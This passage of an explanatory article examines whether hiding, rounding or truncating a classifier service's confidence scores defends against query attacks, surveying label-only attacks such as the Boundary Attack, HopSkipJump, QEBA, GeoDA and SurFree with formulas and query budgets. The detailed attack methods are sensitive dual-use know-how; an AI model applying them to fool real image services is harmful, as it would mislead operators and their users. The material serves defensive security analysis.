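# Hiding, truncating or rounding a classifier's confidence scores as a defense against query attacks

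## What a classifier service can return, and what returning less is meant to stop

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many companies run classifiers as online services, where a customer sends a picture and receives a prediction. The service can also return a confidence score for each class, usually a probability between 0 and 1, or it can withhold some or all of the scores. Security guidance often recommends withholding them, because an attacker who can query the service can use the scores to search for small changes to an input that make the classifier err. Without scores the search is harder, though how much harder depends on what the attacker can do with the output the service still returns.

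### Scores, margin and decision boundary

Given a photograph of a bagel, a classifier with 1,000 classes might compute scores of 0.61374 for bagel, 0.21852 for pretzel, 0.07419 for French loaf, 0.04166 for dough and 0.02083 for bakery. The other 995 classes share the remaining 0.03106, including 0.00002 for piano. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, here bagel. In symbols, $c(x) = \arg\max_i f_i(x)$, where $f_i(x)$ is the score of class $i$ for input $x$. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) caution in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* that these scores are very often not probabilities, even where papers treat them as such. A score of 0.61 need not mean that the classifier is right 61% of the time.

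The margin is the score of the predicted class minus that of its strongest rival: 0.61374 − 0.21852 = 0.39522. An attacker wants to watch this quantity while changing the picture, and so fixes the original class $y$ (bagel) and tracks

$$L(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{t \neq y} f_t(x).$$

This number is positive when the classifier labels the photograph "bagel", zero when bagel ties with another class for the highest score, and negative when another class scores higher. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. If each photograph is a point in a space with one axis per pixel value, the boundary is the surface around the region that the classifier labels "bagel".

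### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated size limit, so that a classifier gives a wrong answer or one the attacker chose. Li and colleagues show two pictures that look like the same bagel to a person, but a neural network labels one of them "piano". An untargeted attack on the bagel succeeds if the classifier returns any label other than bagel, while a targeted attack needs the specific label the attacker picked beforehand. Targeted attacks are generally much harder, and the bagel example suggests why. Pretzel's score starts 0.395 below bagel's, while piano's starts 0.614 below and must also rise above the score of every other class.

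The size limit needs a measure of distance, and two are common. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 colour values, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. The L-infinity distance between two pictures is the largest change to any single value. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. An L2 limit of 3 lets the attacker switch nine values from black to full brightness, or shift all 150,528 by about two brightness steps each. Some papers divide L2 by the number of values and some leave it squared, so their figures are directly comparable only when they use the same definition.

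### What the attacker has to work with

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. An attacker who has the model can compute the gradient of the margin, which is the direction of change in the pixel values that moves the margin fastest. Limiting what the public service returns therefore does not hinder this attacker.

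Returning less makes no difference to a pure transfer attack either, because the attacker doesn't query the target while searching for adversarial examples. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target, makes adversarial examples against it with white-box methods, and submits them to the real service, hoping it makes the same mistake.

Query attacks are the ones the output format can affect. The attacker submits an input, reads the response, adjusts the input and tries again, up to a query budget, which is the maximum number of requests the attacker can make for one adversarial example. A score-based attack uses the confidence scores in the response. A decision-based (or hard-label) attack uses only the predicted label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack and argued that label-only attacks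 should be their own category, partly because deployed systems rarely exposed scores. Attackers can also combine methods, for instance by using a surrogate model to choose which queries to send.

### One prediction in four formats

The table shows the response to the bagel photograph in four formats, before and after a very small change to its pixels.

| Output format | Original photograph | After a very small change |
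|---|---|---|
| Full scores | bagel 0.61374, pretzel 0.21852, and 998 more, down to piano and below | bagel 0.61302, pretzel 0.21897, and 998 more |
| Scores rounded to two decimals | bagel 0.61, pretzel 0.22, French loaf 0.07, and so on; piano 0.00 | bagel 0.61, pretzel 0.22, French loaf 0.07, and so on; piano 0.00 |
| Top-5 list with scores | bagel 0.61374, pretzel 0.21852, French loaf, dough, bakery | bagel 0.61302, pretzel 0.21897, French loaf, dough, bakery |
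| Hard label | bagel | bagel |

Commercial services with many classes usually return a top-k list, which gives the k highest-ranked classes. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) mention Google's Cloud Vision service, which has tens of thousands of labels; few customers would want a score for each. They also point out that a top-1 response with its score still gives more information than a hard label. A service can also leave the scores out of a top-k list, so that the customer gets only the ranking.

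### The case for returning less

The argument for restricting scores is good but limited, and it starts from how score-based attacks work. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes the standard loop. The attacker alters a picture slightly, within the size limit, then queries the service and computes the margin from the returned scores. If the margin went down, the altered picture becomes the new starting point; otherwise the attacker discards it. The loop ends when the margin turns negative or the query budget runs out.

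In the table, the small change lowered the margin from 0.39522 to 0.39405. That is a gain of 0.00117, far too little to change the label, but with full scores the attacker can see it and keep it. About 340 gains of the same size would bring the photograph to the decision boundary. (Real searches do not progress so evenly, and the attacker also pays for the failed tries.)

Other score-based attacks estimate the slope of the margin directly. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual estimator, which in the notation used here is

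$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{L(x+\mu u_i)-L(x)}{\mu}\,u_i .$$

Each $u_i$ is a random direction in pixel space and $\mu$ is a small step size. The fraction measures how steeply the margin rises or falls along that direction. Averaging over $m$ directions gives an approximate gradient, and the attacker then moves the picture in the opposite direction to reduce the margin. Each estimate takes $m$ queries plus one for the starting point.

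If the service returns only the label, both versions of the photograph come back as "bagel". As long as the test steps stay inside the bagel region, every difference in the formula is zero, so the estimated gradient is zero and the accept-or-reject loop has no improvement to accept. The output changes only at the decision boundary. Rounding the scores to two decimals also hides this particular step, but a larger step that pushes a score across a rounding threshold would still change the output.

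So returning only a label does disable these attacks in their ordinary form, and published results show how much attackers gain from scores. Suya and colleagues report that attacks with full scores can find many untargeted adversarial examples in fewer than 100 queries. With a limit of 10,000 queries, they report that the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time, while full-score attacks almost always succeed. *Blacklight* (2020), a paper on detecting query attacks, likewise links the number of queries an attack needs to the amount of information the target returns. These findings cover only the attacks that existed when the papers appeared, and a better label-only attack could need fewer queries.

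Security bodies have turned this reasoning into advice. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a non-profit foundation's guide to AI security, lists a control called "Obscure confidence", which means rounding the scores, reporting coarse ranges or dropping the numbers. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, warns about class scores that end users do not need but that appear in logs or API responses. A web page that displays only "bagel" does not hide the scores if the underlying response still contains them. HITRUST, a body that certifies organisations' security, requires omitting or rounding confidence "so it cannot be used for optimization".

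HITRUST's wording overstates the protection. Its requirement applies when sensitive data went into the model or when the model's architecture is confidential. Those conditions concern secrecy, which is a different problem from adversarial examples. OWASP is more careful, noting that attackers can still estimate confidence by submitting slight variations of an input and watching whether the answer changes. It compares the control to gradient masking, a family of defenses that hide the slope from the attacker without correcting the classifier's errors. It also advises operators to test the reduction in risk instead of assuming it.

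### Why the adversarial examples remain

A label-preserving defense alters the reported scores but never the predicted class. Rounding is one if the service picks the winning class before it rounds, and so is removing the scores altogether. For any defense of this kind there is a short argument that it cannot remove a single adversarial example. For an untargeted attack on the photograph $x_0$ with size limit $\varepsilon$, the set of adversarial examples is

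$$A = \{\,x : \|x - x_0\| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ c(x) \neq c(x_0)\,\}.$$

This definition depends on the scores only through the label $c$. If the defense leaves $c(x)$ unchanged for every input, the decision boundary and the set $A$ are also unchanged. The same holds in the targeted case, where the condition is that $c(x)$ equals the chosen class.

Suppose the classifier labels an altered photograph of the bagel "piano". If the service switches from full scores to bare labels, it will still return "piano" for that photograph. Anyone who found the photograph before the switch can still use it, and so can anyone who finds it with a surrogate model or a stolen copy of the classifier. Fu and colleagues accept this consequence for their own defense, which disguises the margin and keeps the label. They write that it neither helps nor harms against label-only attacks.

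Other defenses do change the set $A$. Adversarial training, for example, moves the boundary by retraining the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. That can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, which is a large part of why operators find output restriction attractive. Output restriction takes few resources and leaves all predictions unchanged, including the wrong ones.

Brendel and colleagues argued in 2017 that attacks relying on gradients or scores are easy to obstruct, so when a model withstands them, it is hard to tell whether the model is robust or the attacks were weak. They connected this problem to premature claims of robustness in the field.

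### Why a richer response is never safer

An attacker can always discard information. Given the full list of scores, anyone can pick out the largest and ignore the rest, which leaves a hard label. Any attack designed for a label-only service therefore runs without loss on a full-score service, with the same queries and the same chance of success. Write $S^*(Q)$ for the success rate of the best possible attack with a budget of $Q$ queries. Then

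$$S^*_{\text{full}}(Q) \;\ge\; S^*_{\text{label}}(Q) \quad \text{for every } Q.$$

When an attacker can compute one response format from another, the richer format is at least as useful to the best attacker. Full scores are therefore at least as useful as rounded scores or a top-5 list. The argument doesn't rank rounded scores against a top-5 list, because neither can be computed from the other. Two decimals for all 1,000 classes cover more classes, but five decimals for five classes are more precise, so only experiments can compare them.

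The argument also applies to scores that the service deliberately falsifies. As long as the response includes the true predicted label, an attacker can ignore the scores and use only the label. False scores can waste the time of an attacker who relies on them, but against the best possible attack they protect no better than returning the label alone.

All of this concerns the best possible attack, which nobody has. Known attacks may make poor use of a rich response. When Suya and colleagues tested targeted attacks on a service that returned the top class with its score, a label-only attack mostly did better than the attacks built to use the score. In an evaluation, a service that returns more information can therefore resist attack longer than one that returns less. Such a result reflects a weakness in the attacks, and an operator who chose the richer output because of it would be relying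 on nobody improving them.

Together, the two arguments imply that restricting the output can only increase the number of queries needed to find an adversarial example. Recent defenses describe this as their aim. Javeri and colleagues, for example, keep the top label and try to increase the number of queries an attack needs. The increase can be worthwhile. OWASP calculates that an attack of 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query per minute. If returning only a label multiplied that count by ten, the attack would take about ten weeks, with many more chances for someone to notice. But if the service had no rate limit, the same tenfold increase might add only a minute to a 100-query attack.

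The operator therefore needs to know how much harder a given format makes the best known attacks, and what legitimate users lose. A customer who receives only the label "bagel" cannot tell whether its score was 0.61 or 0.99. OWASP makes an exception for medical decision support and other safety-critical uses, where people need the confidence level to do their work, but still recommends giving the least detail necessary.

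## Following the decision boundary: the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump

A hard label changes only at the decision boundary, so a decision-based attack has to work there. To reach the boundary, the attacker starts on the wrong side of it, with a picture that the classifier already mislabels. This picture can look nothing like the original. The attacker then moves it towards the original while checking that the label stays wrong.

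Brendel and colleagues built the Boundary Attack on this idea and presented it as the first effective label-only attack on deep networks trained on natural photographs. A full run took about a million queries per picture. Two years later, *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reduced that to thousands. Its method can also be used to calculate how much an attacker loses when a service returns a label instead of a score, and the loss per query is smaller than one might expect.

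### The Boundary Attack step by step

For an untargeted attack the starting picture is noise. The attacker draws every pixel value at random between 0 and 255, and draws again if the classifier happens to answer "bagel". For a targeted attack the starting picture is any image that the classifier assigns to the target class, such as a photograph of a piano. Write $x_0$ for the bagel photograph, $x$ for the current picture and $r = \|x - x_0\|$ for the L2 distance between them. The attack then repeats one cycle:

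1. Draw random noise, scale it to a small fraction $\delta$ of $r$, and add it to $x$. Adjust the result so that it is again exactly $r$ away from the photograph. This is a sideways step, along a sphere with the photograph at its centre.
2. Query the service. If the answer is "bagel", discard the step and draw new noise.
3. If the label is still wrong, move the picture towards the photograph by a small fraction $\epsilon$ of $r$ and query again. If the label is wrong here too, this picture becomes the new $x$.

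The attack adjusts both fractions as it runs. Close to a flat boundary, a short random sideways step is equally likely to end on either side, so about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. The attack shortens $\delta$ if far fewer do, because the steps are then too long for the boundary to look flat, and lengthens it if half or more do. It adjusts the inward fraction $\epsilon$ by the same kind of rule. As the picture approaches a point where the boundary comes closest to the photograph, only tiny inward moves succeed, so $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero and the attack ends.

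The attack keeps only mislabelled pictures, so the attacker always has one that fools the classifier. The search reduces the difference between that picture and the original, and the attack succeeds once the difference falls below the size limit, usually long before the search converges.

### Small changes at a high price

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three white-box attacks on 250 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. FGSM changes every pixel value in a single step along the gradient, DeepFool takes repeated steps towards what looks like the nearest boundary, and the Carlini–Wagner attack runs a long optimization. The table gives the median squared change per pixel value, in units of 10⁻⁷, for three networks.

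| Attack | What it uses | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | gradient | 10 | 10 | 9.7 |
| DeepFool | gradient | 0.75 | 1.9 | 0.52 |
| Carlini–Wagner | gradient | 2.2 | 5.7 | 0.76 |
| Boundary Attack | label only | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.65 |

On all three networks, the Boundary Attack found smaller changes than Carlini–Wagner and somewhat larger ones than DeepFool. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore find adversarial examples about as close to the original as an attacker with full access to the model can.

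The Boundary Attack needs far more predictions than the attacks that use gradients. Averaged over 20 pictures on ResNet-50, DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations, and Carlini–Wagner needed 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million predictions. Chen and colleagues give the limit of Google's image service at the time as 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, attacking one picture would take about 11 hours.

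Most of those queries go towards precision that no attacker needs, though. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the ResNet-50 figure of 1.0 corresponds to an average change of less than a tenth of one brightness step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. Brendel and colleagues point out that far fewer queries are enough for a change people cannot see. In a targeted example, they started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved it towards a photograph of a cat. After around 10,000 queries, a person would have called it a cat, but the classifier still labelled it "Dalmatian". When Chen and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, its median L2 distance after 20,000 queries was 2.71, or just under two brightness steps per value. At the same request limit, 20,000 queries take 11 minutes.

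### A network with useless scores, and a commercial service

Brendel and colleagues also tried the attack on defensive distillation, a defense that had already failed for reasons that bear on hidden scores. The defender trains a network, then trains a second one to reproduce the first one's scores, with a "temperature" $T$ that softens the scores of both:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

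where $z_i$ is the network's raw output for class $i$. In use, the defender sets $T$ back to 1, which multiplies all the exponents by the old temperature. With $T = 20$, two classes that had scores of 0.73 and 0.27 during training end up at 0.999999998 and 0.000000002. The scores are so close to 1 and 0 that they hardly respond to small changes in the input, and the gradients computed from them vanish. The success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%, until Carlini and Wagner attacked the raw outputs and got it back to almost 100%.

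A distilled network that returns full scores is thus similar to a service that returns only labels. FGSM failed on the distilled network, but the Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, succeeded on both datasets tested. With distillation, the median squared change rose from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 0.0000056 to 0.000013 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Brendel and colleagues call these sizes fairly similar, which is reasonable for MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the L2 distance grew by about half, so the distilled network was somewhat harder to attack there.

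Brendel and colleagues also tested the attack on two models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition online. One recognizes more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores with the names it identified, but the researchers gave the attack only the top name. They counted the attack as successful when Clarifai reported a different name or none at all. A few pictures needed changes only as small as those on ImageNet. Most needed far larger ones, with a squared change per value between 0.001 and 0.01, or roughly 8 to 25 brightness steps, which left slight visible noise in some pictures. The researchers show ten hand-picked pictures, five per model. These show that a label-only attack can work on a commercial service, but an operator cannot use them to estimate a success rate.

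### HopSkipJump: learning from the rejected steps

The Boundary Attack discards every sideways step that the classifier labels "bagel". Chen and colleagues saw this as its main waste. If a step in one direction leads into the bagel region, a step in the opposite direction probably leads out of it, so a rejected step is as informative as an accepted one. Their attack, HopSkipJump, collects many such labels around a single boundary point and combines them to estimate which way the boundary faces. One iteration goes as follows.

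The attacker first runs a binary search between a mislabelled picture and the correctly labelled photograph. Each query tests the blend halfway between the two current endpoints. If the blend is mislabelled, it replaces the mislabelled endpoint. Otherwise, it replaces the correctly labelled one. Each query halves the interval in which the label must change, and the search ends with a picture just on the mislabelled side of the boundary.

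At this picture $x$ the attacker queries $B$ slightly altered copies and averages the alterations, with a plus sign where the label is wrong and a minus sign where it is "bagel":

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \phi(x+\mu u_i)\,u_i, \qquad \phi = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the label is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if it is "bagel".}\end{cases}$$

The $u_i$ are random directions of length 1 and $\mu$ is a small test step, as in the score-based estimator, but this formula weights each direction by a sign instead of the measured change in the margin. The result points away from the bagel region, roughly at right angles to the boundary.

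The attacker then moves the picture in that direction, first trying a step of length $r/\sqrt{t}$ in iteration $t$ and halving it until the label is wrong. This takes the picture well away from the boundary, so the next binary search can bring it closer to the photograph than before.

HopSkipJump refines the plain average by subtracting the mean sign from every weight. If 80 of 100 copies are mislabelled, the mean sign is 0.6, so those 80 get a weight of 0.4 and the other 20 a weight of −1.6. Without the subtraction, the average would lean towards whichever 80 directions happened to come up. Chen and colleagues prove that the subtraction reduces the random error when the labels are clearly uneven.

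They also bound the systematic error, which comes from the curvature of the boundary. Let $K$ limit how quickly the gradient of the margin $L$ can change from one point to the next. If the picture lies exactly on the boundary, the angle between the true direction and the average estimate (over infinitely many random draws) satisfies

$$\cos\angle \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{9K^2\mu^2 d^2}{8\,\|\nabla L(x)\|^2},$$

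where $d$ is the number of pixel values. As $\mu$ shrinks the bound approaches 1, so in the limit the estimate has no systematic error. The factor $d^2$ explains why the test step has to be very small for large pictures. Chen and colleagues set $\mu = r/d$, which cancels $d$ from the bound. The bound says nothing about random error, and with a few hundred directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions the random error is by far the larger of the two.

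*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) traces these ingredients to digital watermarking, where a detector reveals only whether a picture carries a hidden mark. From 1997 on, researchers removed such marks by querying the detector, using its yes-or-no answers to find the boundary by binary search and to estimate gradients. The paper describes HopSkipJump as very similar to an attack on watermarks published in 2006.

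### How much a label loses against an exact score

The two estimators differ only in their weights, so we can calculate how much the attacker loses by not seeing the scores. Suppose the boundary is flat and the picture lies exactly on it. Let $n$ be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, which the attacker wants to know. For convenience, we draw each entry of the random directions $u_i$ from a standard normal distribution. Their length then differs from 1, but only the direction of the average matters.

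Each $u_i$ has a component $z_i = n \cdot u_i$ along the true direction, and $z_i$ is itself a standard normal number. With labels, the attacker learns only its sign. The average of $\text{sign}(z_i)\,u_i$ has a component along $n$ equal to the average of $|z_i|$, which is close to $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$. In each of the other $d-1$ dimensions it contains an average of $B$ random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, which is pure noise of typical size $1/\sqrt{B}$. Together these noise components have a length of about $\sqrt{d/B}$. The cosine between the estimate and the truth is therefore

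$$\cos_{\text{label}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sqrt{2/\pi + d/B}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\pi d}{2B}}}.$$

With exact scores the attacker learns $z_i$ itself, up to a constant factor, and averages $z_i u_i$. The component along $n$ is now the average of $z_i^2$, which is close to 1, and the noise has the same length as before:

$$\cos_{\text{score}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{d}{B}}}.$$

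The formulas agree when the label-only attacker uses $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$ times as many directions. Under these assumptions, needing these extra directions is the only disadvantage of seeing a sign instead of a score, however many decimals the score has.

For a picture with $d = 150{,}528$ and $B = 1{,}000$ directions, the cosine is 0.065 with labels and 0.081 with scores. Both estimates are more than 85 degrees off the true direction, but a single random direction is much worse, with a typical cosine of 0.0026. Suppose the boundary is flat and at distance 1 from the photograph. An attacker who walks from the photograph along a direction with cosine $c$ crosses the boundary after a distance of $1/c$, which is about 388 for a random direction, 15.4 for the label-based estimate and 12.3 for the score-based one. The thousand labels therefore remove nearly all of the extra distance beyond 1,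 and exact scores would remove only a little more.

The label formula is supported by a result in *QEBA*, where Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) prove that for $B$ random orthogonal directions, the expected cosine approaches $c_d\sqrt{B/d}$ as the test step shrinks, with $c_d$ between 0.64 and 1. For 100 directions and the same picture size, they report a cosine of about 0.02, and the formula above gives 0.021.

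The factor of 1.57 depends on several assumptions. Both attackers use the same simple average, though fitting the scores by least squares would raise the score-based cosine only from 0.0812 to 0.0815. The scores must be exact and change linearly over the test step. The boundary must be flat over the same distance, and the picture must lie on it. Only the label-only attacker has to meet this last condition, and doing so takes queries.

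### The cost of reaching the boundary

A test step of length $\mu$ in a random direction moves the picture only about $\mu/\sqrt{d}$ towards or away from the boundary, because nearly all of the step runs parallel to it. If the picture is three times that distance inside the mislabelled region, only about one test step in 740 crosses the boundary, so a batch of 100 will usually return 100 identical labels. A score would still reveal the slope there, but an attacker who sees only labels has to search for a point within about $\mu/\sqrt{d}$ of the boundary.

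With $\mu = r/d$, the typical movement across the boundary is $r/d^{3/2}$, so for L2 attacks Chen and colleagues stop the binary search when the remaining stretch is a fraction $d^{-3/2}$ of the line between the two pictures. For 150,528 pixel values this fraction is about 0.000000017, and $\log_2(d^{3/2}) = 25.8$, so the search takes 26 halvings, each using one query. In the worst case, the picture ends up one typical movement away from the boundary, where the labels split 84 to 16 and the factor of 1.57 rises to about 2.3.

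The search takes far fewer queries than the estimate that follows it. An estimate from 100 score differences takes 101 queries, including one for the starting point. To match it, the label-only attacker needs 183 queries, 157 for the directions and 26 for the search. The ratio between the two totals falls towards 1.57 as the batches get larger.

At a distance of $r = 10$, HopSkipJump's test step changes a typical pixel value by 0.00000017, about 23,000 times less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. A step this small works when the attacker can pass unrounded pixel values to the model, as in a laboratory test. A service that accepts only ordinary image files rounds such changes away, so the attacker has to take much larger test steps and accept more error from curvature. The laboratory figures may therefore somewhat overstate how well the attack would work against a real service.

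Maho and colleagues found that label-only attacks need about ten times as many queries as score-based attacks, and the loss per direction accounts for only a small part of that gap. The starting point probably explains much of the rest. An attacker with scores can start at the photograph itself, because the margin makes it clear at once whether a small change helped, while an attacker with only labels starts from noise, far from the photograph, and uses most of the queries to get back to it.

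### What 1,000 queries buy

HopSkipJump queries $100\sqrt{t}$ random directions in iteration $t$, which adds up to 838 queries over the first five iterations. Five binary searches add 130 queries, and choosing the step length adds at least one per iteration. The total is about 973, and the sixth iteration would need another 245 queries for its directions, so a limit of 1,000 queries allows five iterations. The same calculation gives 16 iterations for 5,000 queries and 42 for 20,000. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) ran the attack and report 6, 17 and 42 iterations in *GeoDA*.

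Chen and colleagues tested both attacks on ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet photographs from ten classes. The table gives the median distance between a photograph and its best adversarial picture at each query budget.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted, L2 | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted, L2 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
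| Boundary Attack, targeted, L2 | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted, L2 | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted, L-infinity | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted, L-infinity | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

The untargeted L2 distances of 9.75, 2.30 and 0.84 amount to about 6.4, 1.5 and 0.6 brightness steps per value when spread evenly over the picture. HopSkipJump does better with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack does with 20,000. Under an L-infinity limit of 8/255 (0.031), the median untargeted attack takes between 1,000 and 5,000 queries to succeed.

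In targeted attacks, the median L-infinity distance is still 0.091 after 20,000 queries, almost three times that limit. Chen and colleagues write that making a targeted change that people cannot see takes tens of thousands of queries on ImageNet. They suspect that a bad starting picture can also trap the search far from the best solution. So how much protection hard-label output gives depends heavily on whether the attacker needs a specific wrong answer or can use any wrong answer. An untargeted attack is enough to make a filter miss a forbidden picture, but making a face recognition system name a particular person takes a targeted one.

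These medians also vary from one test to the next. Rahmati and colleagues measured HopSkipJump on the same type of network with 350 photographs and got untargeted L2 medians of 14.56, 4.01 and 1.85, between 1.5 and 2.2 times the original figures. Suya and colleagues found that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, which looks low compared with the untargeted results here but plausible compared with the targeted ones. Interpreting a success rate requires knowing the attack's goal, the size limit and the set of pictures.

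### Defenses that hide the slope and defenses that move the boundary

HopSkipJump needs neither gradients nor scores from the model, so defenses that only obscure these should not slow it much. Chen and colleagues tested this on MNIST with an L-infinity perturbation limit of 0.3. Against a distilled network, the attack succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000.

They also built a classifier with no gradient. It turns every pixel black or white using a threshold, then passes the result to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. With a threshold of 0.1, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within an L2 distance of 3 for about 96% of pictures, using 1,000 queries. With a threshold of 0.5, where a pixel has to change much more before it flips, the median distance reached 3 after 3,000 queries, and the success rate reached 99% after 25,000.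 On this second version, the Boundary Attack's median distance was still 5 after 25,000 queries.

Adversarial training gave a very different result. On a network trained in this way, 50,000 queries got HopSkipJump a success rate of only 11.0%, slightly more than the 7.4% of a white-box attack called BIM. Here the boundary itself had moved, and full access to the model helped no more than labels did. For an operator this is the most useful contrast in the paper. A restricted output delays an attacker who would eventually succeed, whereas on the adversarially trained network most pictures had no adversarial example within the limit that either attack could find. (Handwritten digits are an easy case for adversarial training, as Chen and colleagues note.)

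They name two measures that might hinder all decision-based attacks, since these have to query near the boundary. A service could limit such queries or return "unknown" whenever its confidence is low. The second measure puts a strip of "unknown" between the bagel region and its neighbours, so a picture just outside the bagel region no longer gets a wrong label. Whether this helps depends on the attacker's aim. Brendel and colleagues counted an empty answer from Clarifai as a success, and an attacker who only wants to avoid the label "bagel" can follow the edge of the "unknown" strip as before.

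### Searching fewer dimensions: GeoDA, QEBA and SurFree

The formula for labels contains $d$ and $B$ only as the ratio $d/B$. An attacker who cannot afford more queries can therefore get the same benefit by searching fewer dimensions, provided the true direction lies largely within them. In photographs it often does. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so smooth, low-frequency patterns capture much of the direction that the attacker needs. If a subspace has $n$ dimensions and contains a share $\rho$ of the true direction's length, the estimate becomes

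$$\cos_{\text{label}} \approx \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\pi n}{2B}}}.$$

QEBA applies this idea to HopSkipJump, keeping the same cycle but drawing the random directions from a chosen subspace, for example by smoothly enlarging a small noise image or mixing only low-frequency patterns. Li and colleagues report $\rho = 0.5$ for a subspace with one sixteenth of the dimensions. With 1,000 directions, the formula then gives a cosine of 0.126, nearly double the 0.065 for the full space and also higher than the 0.081 of an attacker who has exact scores but searches all dimensions. With 100 directions, the cosine doubles from about 0.02 to 0.04. Li and colleagues give 0.06, which is more than their own theorem allows for that number of directions. A subspace chosen at random brings no gain, because it contains correspondingly less of the true direction. The score-based attacker can use the same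 trick, so it does not close the gap between the two, but it lowers the number of queries an operator can assume an attack will need. Li and colleagues also used QEBA successfully against two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft Azure.

GeoDA relies more heavily on the boundary being flat. It searches along the estimated direction from the original photograph rather than from the current picture, since the shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it. Real boundaries curve a little, so GeoDA repeats the process from each new boundary point. Early estimates can be rough because there is still much to gain, and Rahmati and colleagues show that each iteration should use a fixed multiple of the previous iteration's queries, about 1.4 in their experiments. With a low-frequency subspace, their median L2 distances for untargeted attacks were 8.16, 2.51 and 1.01 at 1,000, 5,000 and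 20,000 queries. Without the subspace they were 11.76, 3.35 and 1.06, so the restriction helps most when queries are scarce. For L-infinity, the median at 1,000 queries was 0.022, within the limit of 8/255, compared with 0.062 for HopSkipJump in the same test.

SurFree does without the estimate. Maho and colleagues noticed that while HopSkipJump, QEBA and GeoDA collect labels for an estimate, the adversarial picture doesn't improve. SurFree uses those queries to try directions instead. It picks a random direction at right angles to the line from the photograph to the current picture. In the plane defined by this direction and the line, it tests points on a circle whose diameter runs from the photograph to the current picture. If the two pictures are a distance $r$ apart, a point on the circle at an angle $\theta$ from the line is at distance $r\cos\theta$ from the photograph, so a mislabelled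 picture at 30 degrees cuts the distance by 13%. The attack tries large angles first, on both sides of the line, and refines the first success with a binary search over the angle. If none of the angles works, it tries another direction. If the boundary crosses the plane in a straight line, the closest mislabelled point in the plane is on the circle.

Maho and colleagues ran all four attacks on ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, with 350 ImageNet photographs and the same starting picture for each attack. The table shows the share of photographs for which each attack got within an L2 distance of 10, or about 6.6 brightness steps per value.

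| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13% | 23% | 40% |
| GeoDA | 25% | 52% | 70% |
| QEBA | 32% | 46% | 69% |
| SurFree | 44% | 57% | 73% |

With a stricter limit of 5, SurFree succeeded for 23%, 31% and 50% of photographs. Its lead is clearest at small budgets, and QEBA overtakes it at around 3,750 queries. At 10,000 queries, the mean distances are 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for HopSkipJump and 4.63 for GeoDA. GeoDA's result seems to conflict with Rahmati and colleagues' own test, in which GeoDA stayed ahead of HopSkipJump up to 20,000 queries. The difference may arise because the two tests used different networks and one reports means and the other medians, but new attacks also often look best in the papers that introduce them.

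A later attack, *CGBA* (2023), combines the two approaches. It estimates the direction of the boundary from labels, as HopSkipJump does, and then uses this estimate to guide a search along a semicircle. The stated reasons for this design are that GeoDA becomes less effective once the boundary is curved enough, and that SurFree doesn't use the boundary's direction.

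## Searching along rays: OPT, Sign-OPT and RayS

HopSkipJump and its relatives start from a mislabelled picture and move it closer to the original photograph. Another family of label-only attacks searches for the best direction in which to change the photograph. The attacker follows a straight line, or ray, away from the photograph and finds how far along it the label changes. Some rays never cross the decision boundary, and the one that crosses it at the shortest distance gives the smallest adversarial change.

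### OPT: a distance that labels can measure

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, introduced this approach with an attack called OPT. For a direction $\theta$, they define the distance at which the label flips:

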